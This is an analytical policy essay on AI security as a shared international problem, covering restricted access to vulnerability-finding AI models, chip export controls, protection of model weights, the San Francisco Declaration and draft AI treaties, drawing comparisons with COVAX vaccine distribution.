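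The WHO and two other international health bodies had set up COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme, in 2020 to prevent this. Rich states could use it to buy their own vaccines, while donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries and territories. Many rich states joined but also made their own deals with manufacturers, much like the players in the 34-country experiment who paid into the common pool and also bought private protection.

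COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. It had raised just over $2 billion for poorer countries by the end of 2020, when richer buyers had already signed their largest contracts. COVAX's main supplier, the Serum Institute of India, stopped exporting in spring 2021. India, itself a poor country, was facing a severe epidemic, and its government kept the doses that poorer countries depended on. Shipments to COVAX did not resume until November.

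Some of the donated doses arrived too late to use. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because they were about to expire, and Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses. Some places were also short of refrigerators, health workers and people willing to be vaccinated. So the states' own capacity limited protection towards the end of the year, while access to doses had been the main limit at the beginning.

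### Whether the delay harmed richer states

The delay clearly led to many deaths in poor countries. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a model to estimate that nearly 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021.

Evidence of harm to rich states is weaker and consists mostly of forecasts. *COVID-19 and the cost of vaccine nationalism* (Hafner et al., 2020) estimated that high-income countries would lose about $119 billion a year, through lower demand for their services and exports, if the poorest countries went without vaccines. Supplying those countries would cost $25 billion. *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı et al., 2021) also counted interruptions to supply chains and concluded that advanced economies might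 bear up to 49 per cent of the global cost in 2021, even if all of their own people were vaccinated. Advanced economies grew by about 5 per cent that year. They might have grown faster with healthier trading partners, so this growth does not refute the forecasts, but no record shows a loss of the size predicted.

The main COVID-19 variants are poor evidence that unequal vaccine distribution was to blame for them. Many people had expected it to do damage through new variants, and more infections do give a virus more chances to change. But Alpha spread from Britain, and Delta appeared in India in late 2020, both before mass vaccination had begun. Scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021, and it later infected vast numbers of people in rich countries. Nobody knows where it arose. South Africa had asked manufacturers that month to postpone deliveries because it had more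 doses than people coming forward for them. Two doses gave only limited protection against catching Omicron, so wider vaccination might have slowed it but not stopped it.

If the forecasts of economic loss were right, rich states had a selfish reason to pay for other countries' vaccines. But in early 2021 doses were scarce however much states were willing to pay, so sending one abroad meant that someone at home waited longer, and no government wanted to explain that to its voters. By the time doses were plentiful, most people in rich countries had some protection and their governments had less to gain from helping. The episode looks more like states protecting themselves first than like free-riding on a vaccine that others had paid for. States could, however, free-ride on one another's donations to COVAX.

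### AI models that find software flaws

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which are software flaws the makers do not yet know about. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but its Project Glasswing scheme let selected organisations use it to search their own code. These included 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 others that Anthropic did not name, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026).

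Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the company's claims about the model. The institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. FinDev Gateway notes that some security experts nevertheless regarded the model as the next step in a familiar trend.

The US government had access too, and Anthropic later offered it to the European Union. OpenAI soon followed with a limited release of its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI gave access to the European Commission and offered "trusted access" to security specialists whose identity and work it had verified. Chatham House wrote that the rest of the world was excluded, and that most governments and central banks might come to depend on American firms for their cyber security.

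Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, which brought the total to about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new organisations. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists 14 of the countries, all of them friendly to the United States. All except India are high-income countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America, although the list may be incomplete.

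Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is only 200,000, its partners in June made up one in a thousand of them. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. This is reasonable for a tool that can be used for attacks, but it can exclude those with the weakest security.

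Later in June, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to such models, then reversed the decision. When a foreign company loses access, the repairs it has already installed keep working, but it can no longer use the model to search new code. The United States still has the power to cut off access, so a state that relies on these models has to plan for another suspension. That could come during a crisis, as India's ban on vaccine exports did, because Washington would then have the most reason to keep the best tools at home.

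### How far a repair protects outsiders

States without access can still benefit from what the partners do with it. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Many of the newcomers maintain software that many other organisations use, and Anthropic estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner repairs its software, every user who installs the repair is safer, including users in countries without access. In this respect a repair, unlike an early dose of vaccine, is a public good.

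Finding and writing the repair is therefore close to a best-shot task, but each organisation has to install it itself. Software that only one country or company uses may get no repair at all, because no Glasswing partner has a reason to search the code that runs a small bank's payment system or a provincial tax office.

Public figures are lacking on how fast Glasswing's repairs reach poorer states, so the evidence is indirect. Even rich organisations can be slow to install repairs. In May 2017, the malicious code WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England and spread to over 200,000 computers worldwide, two months after Microsoft had issued a repair for the flaw it used. Poorer countries have fewer people to pass on warnings, as the figures for national response teams show.

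The ITU also measured the use of DNSSEC, a long-established safeguard that helps stop internet users being sent to fake addresses. In Africa, 0.43 per cent of providers had adopted it, compared with 11.28 per cent in Europe. Adoption was 1.52 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, which includes several rich countries, and 13.13 per cent in a group of former Soviet states. Income evidently explains only part of the difference. Whether a provider adopts an optional safeguard is also an imperfect guide to how fast its customers install urgent repairs.

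### Restricted access or general release

The case for restricting access depends on defenders using their head start before attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Google reported that a criminal group had already used AI to find a flaw in Google's software.

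Suppose attackers get a comparable model nine months after the first partners do. A software maker takes four months to find and fix a flaw. A well-staffed organisation then installs the fix within two months, and a poorly staffed one within eight.

| When attackers get the model | Well-staffed organisation exposed | Poorly staffed organisation exposed |
|---|---|---|
| After nine months (restricted access) | Never | 3 months |
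| At once (general release) | 6 months | 12 months |

With these numbers, the poorly staffed organisation is better off if neither it nor attackers ever had access to the model, though restriction still leaves it worse protected than the well-staffed one. The comparison changes for an organisation that relies on locally written software, because nobody repairs that software under restricted access and attackers can search it from the ninth month. With early access and staff able to use the model, the organisation might have repaired the software itself before then.

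The table makes restriction look safer than it may be, because it leaves out what attackers can learn from a published repair. They can find the flaw by comparing the old version of the software with the new one. In the example, they could then attack from the fourth month, without waiting for a better model. The well-staffed organisation would be exposed for two months and the poorly staffed one for eight. Fast repairs at the source can therefore increase the danger for anyone who is slow to install them.

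Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. More access to the model would not remove it, and might make it worse if volunteers who maintain free software received thousands of extra reports. Help with staff and installation may be worth more to a poor country than the model itself. The ITU has provided some help, giving training, fellowships and tools to 32 of the least developed countries and six small island states, but its programme is small for the size of the problem. Banking Exchange's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Raise Fresh Risks for Financial Stability, IMF Warns* reports that the IMF thinks emerging markets face the biggest risks from AI-driven attacks.

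There are also options between restricted access and general release. Anthropic offers a product that searches code with its publicly available models, and it has promised to let many more organisations use Mythos-level capabilities for specific defensive tasks. But defenders and attackers can make the same request, and in June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards precise enough for general release.

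### Alignment or coordination

Chatham House describes two courses for middle powers, states with some influence but no leading AI company. The first is alignment. A state offers an American or Chinese company something it wants, such as public data, energy or preferential treatment, and hopes to get advanced models or help with AI infrastructure in return. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, obtained nationwide access to OpenAI's chatbot. Chatham House grants that staying close to the United States or China makes some sense, because the next big advance is unlikely to come from anywhere else. But it points out that alignment does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and that building data centres does little for cyber defence. The June suspension supports the first objection.

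Chatham House prefers the second course, coordination. Middle powers already belong to a loose network for sharing information about AI risks. Its members include the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Middle powers could use the network to exchange warnings and send response teams across borders, and they could negotiate with AI companies as a group. A large group of buyers would have some influence because the companies want customers to trust them and want to avoid a breakdown that affects everybody. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

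Coordination could help its members install repairs sooner, which access alone does not do, though it would not give them a model as capable as Mythos. Members can undermine coordination by leaving the bargaining to others or making separate deals. If ten states negotiate together and the three largest each accept a private offer, the remaining seven have less to offer and will probably get worse terms. A state can also combine coordination with access, as Britain does by belonging to the network and having early access through its AI Security Institute.

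Chatham House wrote for middle powers. The poorest states have fewer options, because they have little data, energy or business to offer an AI company, and a group that shares warnings is of limited use to a government with nobody to act on them.

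## Securing compute, model weights and research: the costs and the agreements so far

The middle powers Chatham House discusses want access to advanced AI. The governments and companies that already have it are trying to keep parts of it from rivals and criminals, and they depend on one another to do so. Chips can leave through a partner's port, thieves can copy a model from its data centre, and engineers can take methods out of its laboratories. How far one country's lapse undoes the others' work depends on whether it fails to guard chips, models or methods.

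### Chips and the laxest country

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that nearby Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres there. Other chips were smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

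Trade figures can exaggerate how many chips leak. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, billed 18 per cent of its sales in its 2025 financial year to Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there, because customers use Singapore for invoicing. Southeast Asia also has data centres that serve ordinary customers, which may account for some of the chips shipped to the region.

Chip control is closer to what Arce and Sandler call a weaker-link good than to a weakest-link good, because every country's checks count, though the laxest country's count most. Restricted chips tend to leave through the country with the laxest checks, but one leaked chip does far less damage than one case of smallpox did. Suppose five countries import 100,000 chips each, and four let 1 per cent leak while the fifth lets 20 per cent leak, for a total of 24,000. Halving the leaks in all four careful countries would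 cut the total by 2,000, while halving them in the fifth would cut it by 10,000, or by less if the buyers it turns away try one of the other four.

The supplier also has more power than anyone in Hirshleifer's island story. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and US export law still applies to chips made with American technology after they have left the factory. Washington can therefore set conditions for a data centre in Malaysia whether or not the Malaysian government agrees.

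### Weights and the least guarded copy

A developer may keep copies of a model in several data centres to serve its users. Suppose five copies each have a 1 per cent chance of theft in a given year, and a sixth, in a badly run data centre, has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the overall chance that somebody steals the model is about 24 per cent. Halving the risk for all five safer copies lowers this overall chance to 22 per cent, while halving the risk for the sixth lowers it to 14 per cent. Deleting the sixth copy lowers it to 5 per cent.

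A developer can remove a weak link by keeping fewer copies of a model's weights. A region that loses its copy may get slower service, and its government will no longer have an advanced model on its own soil, which matters if that government already worries about losing access in a crisis.

The weakest-link rule fits less well when several developers have models of similar ability. A thief who wants any one of them will try the least protected, so better security at one company may send him to another. If someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, guarding the secret ones no longer keeps that ability out of anyone's hands. Several Chinese companies regularly publish the weights of their models. Securing a model's weights therefore delays the spread of its abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far the model is ahead of those anyone can download.

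A thief also needs chips to run stolen model weights, but only a few for a single copy. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Running 100,000 copies at once would take about 800,000 chips. Chip controls can therefore limit a rival state's large-scale use of stolen weights, but they give little protection against a small group that needs only one copy.

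### Research

Keeping research secret is a weakest-link task, because anyone who knows a method can leak it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Google can spend far more on security than a university or a start-up, yet it could not prevent the theft. But a thief may lack the experience to use the files. Other laboratories also often discover the same method independently, so some methods stop being secret however well they are guarded.

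Inventing a better way to guard AI is more like a best-shot task. Once one state works out how to run a model on hardware that keeps its weights encrypted, others can use the method without repeating the research. They still have to buy the hardware and train people to run it, just as each organisation has to install a software patch written by someone else.

### Copying as free-riding

A company that copies a rival's model free-rides on the rival's investment in training it. This hurts the investor more than free-riding does in the alliance models, because the copy competes with the original, whereas a small ally protected by a larger one's army doesn't usually make that army less useful to its owner. Suppose training a model costs 100, and the model earns 150 if nobody copies it but only 80 if somebody does. A developer that puts the chance of copying above about 71 per cent would expect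 to lose money, so it would not train the model.

A model can be copied without a break-in. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of use by training its own models on answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026. Critics point out that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Cheap copies also benefit users who could not afford the original. Whether copying does more harm than good depends partly on what the copied model can do.

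Developers also have too little reason to prevent theft, because much of the harm would fall on others. Suppose that the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business and the rest of the world $8 billion through cyberattacks and other misuse, and that a $300 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The developer would save only $200 million on average, so it wouldn't buy the measure, although the total saving would be $1 billion. If $3 billion of the outside harm would fall in the developer's own country, its government would have good reason to pay for or require the measure. If only $0.5 billion would fall there, the government wouldn't pay the full cost either, and the measure would need money from abroad.

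### Who has the compute

Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough, since the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The largest cluster at the time, Colossus, belonged to the American company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. Researchers at Oxford University found that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The industry has built a great deal since these figures were collected.

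Only a few states have large amounts of compute to guard, which should make it easier for them to agree. But smugglers can move chips through a country with no AI industry, where they need only a port and a company willing to be listed as the buyer.

### Five levels of security and their cost

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attack each should be able to stop, and its terms are still the usual ones.

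| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

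Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer people access to them and prepare for theft by their own staff. They thought developers could not yet achieve the fifth level and would need government help to do so.

Companies have since adopted parts of this scheme. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights, aimed at criminals and most other attackers but not at states that single the company out. In its safety framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should guard models with certain dangerous abilities. It called AI safety a global public good and warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. This is the position of the middle group in Kunreuther and Heal's game, whose members invest only if their neighbours do.

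Developers have published little about what the higher security levels cost. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic expected its stronger standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security. That would be 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000, but three to six in a laboratory of 60. Staffing a single post round the clock takes about five people, so the small laboratory would have to devote a much larger share of its staff to the same work.

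Suppose that protecting a model against a determined state costs $300 million a year, wherever the model is. For the owner of a $7 billion cluster, this is about 4 per cent of what the hardware cost. A middle-income country with a national cluster of 2,000 chips, at $40,000 each including the building, would spend $80 million on the cluster and almost four times as much every year to guard it. Only the largest companies and a few governments could afford this. Researchers also work more slowly when they can't reach the model from their own computers, a loss that doesn't appear in a budget.

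A poorer state could avoid the expense by not holding the most valuable weights, but it would then depend on a foreign company. If it does hold them, richer states have a reason to help pay to guard them, as the United States did for the uranium at Vinca.

### Why rivals hold back even safety research

Governments have withheld safety technology from other states before. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without a code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided in the early 1990s not to share this technology with China because it might reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001 some officials in the Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan, although they considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

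With AI, it is even harder to separate safety from capability. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, began partly as a way to make models do what their users intend, but it also made them much easier to sell. Test results for dangerous abilities show a rival how advanced the tester's models are. Helping a rival protect its model weights from criminals also makes them harder for one's own spies to steal. Sharing may also tempt a cautious rival to deploy early, as in the earlier example of two states.

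Rivals can cooperate on some kinds of safety research with less risk than on others. Bucknall and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), concluded that methods of verifying what others are doing and shared protocols for handling AI may be suitable for cooperation. Agreeing on a procedure for reporting accidents, for instance, reveals little to the other side about how to build a better model.

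### The tiered rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in its last days in office, tried to control chips and model weights worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. The first tier was eighteen close allies, all rich, which could buy chips largely freely. Most other countries faced a cap, which in the basic case was about 50,000 leading chips each over three years. China and others under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Companies also needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to many countries.

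The rule bound anyone who exported American chips, and sellers and data centres would have borne most of the cost. Poorer countries would have received no money. Buyers there could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without the order counting towards their country's ceiling, and a government could double that ceiling by agreeing with the United States on export controls and security. This made the rule a kind of club that rewarded better security with more chips. Companies that wanted larger allowances had to meet security standards and report how they used the chips, which would have helped officials find breaches.

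The rule's effectiveness was never tested. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department issued a press release about the rule before companies had to comply in May 2025. In it, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The second tier included Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore, so the tiers did not simply divide rich states from poor ones.

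### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025 the Trump administration's State Department launched Pax Silica, a voluntary group that covers the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the United States and six partners signed its first declaration, while the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing. Tao's (2026) *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that by June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, was expecting 24 members, including Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan.

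On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the ten had been in the second tier of the Biden rule. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

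The signatories agreed that protecting "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure is a shared task. In the full text, printed by Tulsa Today, sensitive technologies cover goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. That is broad enough to include chips, model weights and research, although the text names none of them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories also affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which fits a weakest-link danger.

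The declaration contains no budget, no penalties and no procedure for checking whether signatories guard anything, so each state pays for whatever it chooses to do. According to Tao, the European Commission had called the earlier Pax Silica declaration a political statement that is not legally binding. The practical work is left to working groups. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists five proposed groups, including one on AI security and one on "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains.

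India is the only signatory that is not a high-income country. It and any poorer states that join later can take part in the working groups, and the text recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but nobody has promised them equipment, training or chips. States can still contribute expertise. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that the head of Israel's National AI Directorate said his country would contribute its experience in defence and cyber security. If Israel shares security methods that others can copy, those may be worth more than a financial contribution.

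The declaration is not yet a club in treaty theorists' sense, because it neither penalises outsiders nor guarantees signatories any benefit that outsiders lack. Its easy terms help to explain why states signed, and Harstad gives a similar explanation for participation in the Paris climate agreement. The working groups may add obligations later, but until they do, it will be unclear which states are willing to accept them.

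### The American rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department announced a replacement for the Biden rule on the day of the signing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the new rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November and carries penalties. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if they know that the centre will rent out a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

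A large amount means the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a leading model takes many times that number, and the agency adds up the chips in data centres that work as a single pool, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them. But 750 chips would fill about 90 servers that can each hold a one-terabyte model. The rule therefore restricts training large models more than it restricts running a few dozen copies of a stolen one.

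Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because the agency sees a high risk that chips will be shipped on from there. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. For everyone else, officials will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This gives the five countries a reason to improve their controls, but the poorer ones get no money to do this. Malaysia had already announced that its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

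Most of the cost falls on private companies. Sellers have to find out whom a data centre serves and who ultimately controls those customers. If a centre can't or won't answer, the agency presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A seller also has to consider whether a customer from another country is training models for a Chinese company. As a result, many more people are checking customers than the agency could afford to employ. Its entire 2024 budget was about $191 million, enough to buy some 6,400 chips at $30,000 each.

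Private checks favour data centres with lawyers and good records, as the treaty models predict. A small data centre in a poorer country may be unable to prove that its customers are harmless, even if they all are, and a cautious seller will then refuse to supply it. Companies may also face penalties for what they did in good faith. The agency now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, which will surprise many firms that thought they were complying, and it is urging violators to come forward.

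The agency is also watching for governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from such countries, require more licences or put firms on a trade blacklist. The threat resembles the one Kunreuther and Heal proposed for airlines. It is more credible than most threats in the treaty models because the United States can carry it out alone, although it would lose sales. Buyers could turn to Chinese chips, but in May 2025 the agency warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips would risk breaking American law.

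Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the countries besides China whose companies need a licence under this rule to rent chips at scale, including Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic. These countries are on the list because of arms embargoes, and none of them has an industry that could train a leading model. The restriction has little effect on them for now, since their companies are unlikely to need 750 chips, but they get nothing in return for it.

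Partners in Pax Silica got no general exemption. Singapore is one of the five countries where chip sales now need a licence. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for dealings among companies that the United States has approved in advance. Israeli chip designers can't use one of the two ways of qualifying to have advanced chips made without a licence. All three countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The United States appears unwilling to rely on its partners' vigilance before verifying it. This is reasonable if chips leave through the country with the weakest controls, but it also gives countries less reason to join.

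The rule formally ended the Biden system, including its special control on exporting model weights. The United States now has detailed export controls for chips but no equivalent for weights. The security of weights depends mainly on how much developers choose to spend on protecting them.

The United States restricts chip sales to China but allows some. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened the way to licensed sales of the H200 in China. Sellers may ship China at most half as many H200s as they sell to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them. A partner that turns away Chinese customers may still ask why American companies can sell to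 them directly.

Enforcement can also fail within the supplier country's own government. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government was investigating an executive linked to Megaspeed International over possible chip smuggling, and that Bessent had faulted the Commerce Department for not blacklisting the company. The new rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued it.

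### China's objection and the American answer

On 16 November the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" that all parties should develop and govern together. She objected to dividing countries by ideology or forming "exclusive groupings". The US State Department had already addressed this kind of objection when it launched Pax Silica. It said the initiative was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, not to isolate any one country (VOA 2026).

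The San Francisco Declaration supports the American answer because it doesn't name China. However, the rule issued the same day applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, and the agency says it wants to stop the companies it covers from training advanced models on American chips. China can't join the group of trusted buyers by improving its customs checks. From China's point of view, the other states are paying to preserve an American lead, so its refusal to cooperate is not free-riding.

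China's objection has some support among American allies. Tao cites a Euronews report that France regarded Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". But if weights are only as safe as their least guarded copy, a group that admits every state without checking its security will make its members less safe. It is difficult to set an entry standard that measures how well a state guards its assets.

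China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and a suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. An outsider that supplies treaty members with essential minerals can penalize them in return, though treaty models often assume that outsiders accept penalties without retaliating.

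### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have still begun to discuss shared dangers. In September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the talks. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

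The channel was not yet operating on 16 November, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Until then, warnings had depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent planned to use that week's talks in Shenzhen to work out how the two sides would warn each other and how they might share ways of testing advanced systems.

Only the two governments would use the channel, and it should cost each of them very little. Poorer states would benefit without paying if a warning stopped an accident from spreading or kept either government from mistaking it for an attack. This free-riding does no harm, because the channel would cost the same however many states it protected.

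Getting each side to report incidents is the hard part. A government that admits to an accident reveals something about its systems and may have to answer for the damage. If it stays silent, the other side can't easily tell whether anything happened. China's concealment of SARS showed how tempting it is to keep quiet. Governments are more likely to use a channel to report incidents that the other side would discover anyway, because explaining those early helps the sender.

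After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. The Czech news site iDNES.cz quotes Trump as saying that he favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but that he and Xi had not discussed what these would be. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

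## Draft AI treaties and how they deal with free riders

The agreements signed so far leave each state to decide how carefully it guards its chips, model weights and research. Researchers have drafted stricter agreements, with rules on who would inspect, who would pay and what states that don't join would lose. Governments have not adopted any of the four designs compared here.

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the drafters think it could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, perhaps for decades, under a council of the United States and China.

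*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting development continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that met those standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which companies could train very large models unless auditors found the risk unacceptable.

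The fourth design is a partnership to build AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers pool their money, chips and researchers to train leading models of their own. A state with that option has less reason to accept terms set by Washington and Beijing.

| | Halt to superintelligence | Secure Chips Agreement and agency | Conditional treaty | Middle-power partnership |
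|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a party must secure | Clusters above 16 H100 chips, training runs, some research | Very large training runs, weights, the newest chips | Development above a compute threshold | Pooled chips, data and models |
| Who verifies | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | National regulators, later the agency | A network of national AI safety institutes | The members jointly |
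| Who pays | Council members for the joint body, each party for its own controls | Companies, for their own compliance | Governments, through their institutes | The members jointly |
| What a poor state gives up | Unsupervised clusters and large training runs | Little, unless it wants many chips | Little, unless a large developer works there | Money or resources, if it can join |
| What a poor state receives | Supervised chips | Chips, training, help with computing | Perhaps support from a regional institute | Guaranteed access to models, if it can join |
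| What an outsider loses | Chips, and in the last resort its data centres | Large supplies of the newest chips | Perhaps trade in AI products | Guaranteed access |
| Who can start | The United States and China | A few chip-supplying states | States with institutes | Any capable group of middle powers |

The regional institutes and the trade penalty come from other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review.

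### Limits on training, chips and research

Treaty drafters usually measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Companies could keep running their existing models.

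The treaty also bans some research, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Stopping this research, like keeping research secret, is a weakest-link task.

Drafters disagree about where to set the compute threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which he expected to affect only the largest companies. This choice determines which states have to take part. A university in a poor country with 20 H100 chips would have to accept inspectors under the superintelligence treaty, but would have no new duties under Belfield's plan.

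Under the conditional treaty, a developer above the threshold would face audits of its models, information security and risk management, and the safety institutes could order a pause. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a decision to pause would rest partly on judgement. The state that has to stop would be tempted to dispute that judgement.

### Inspection and its price

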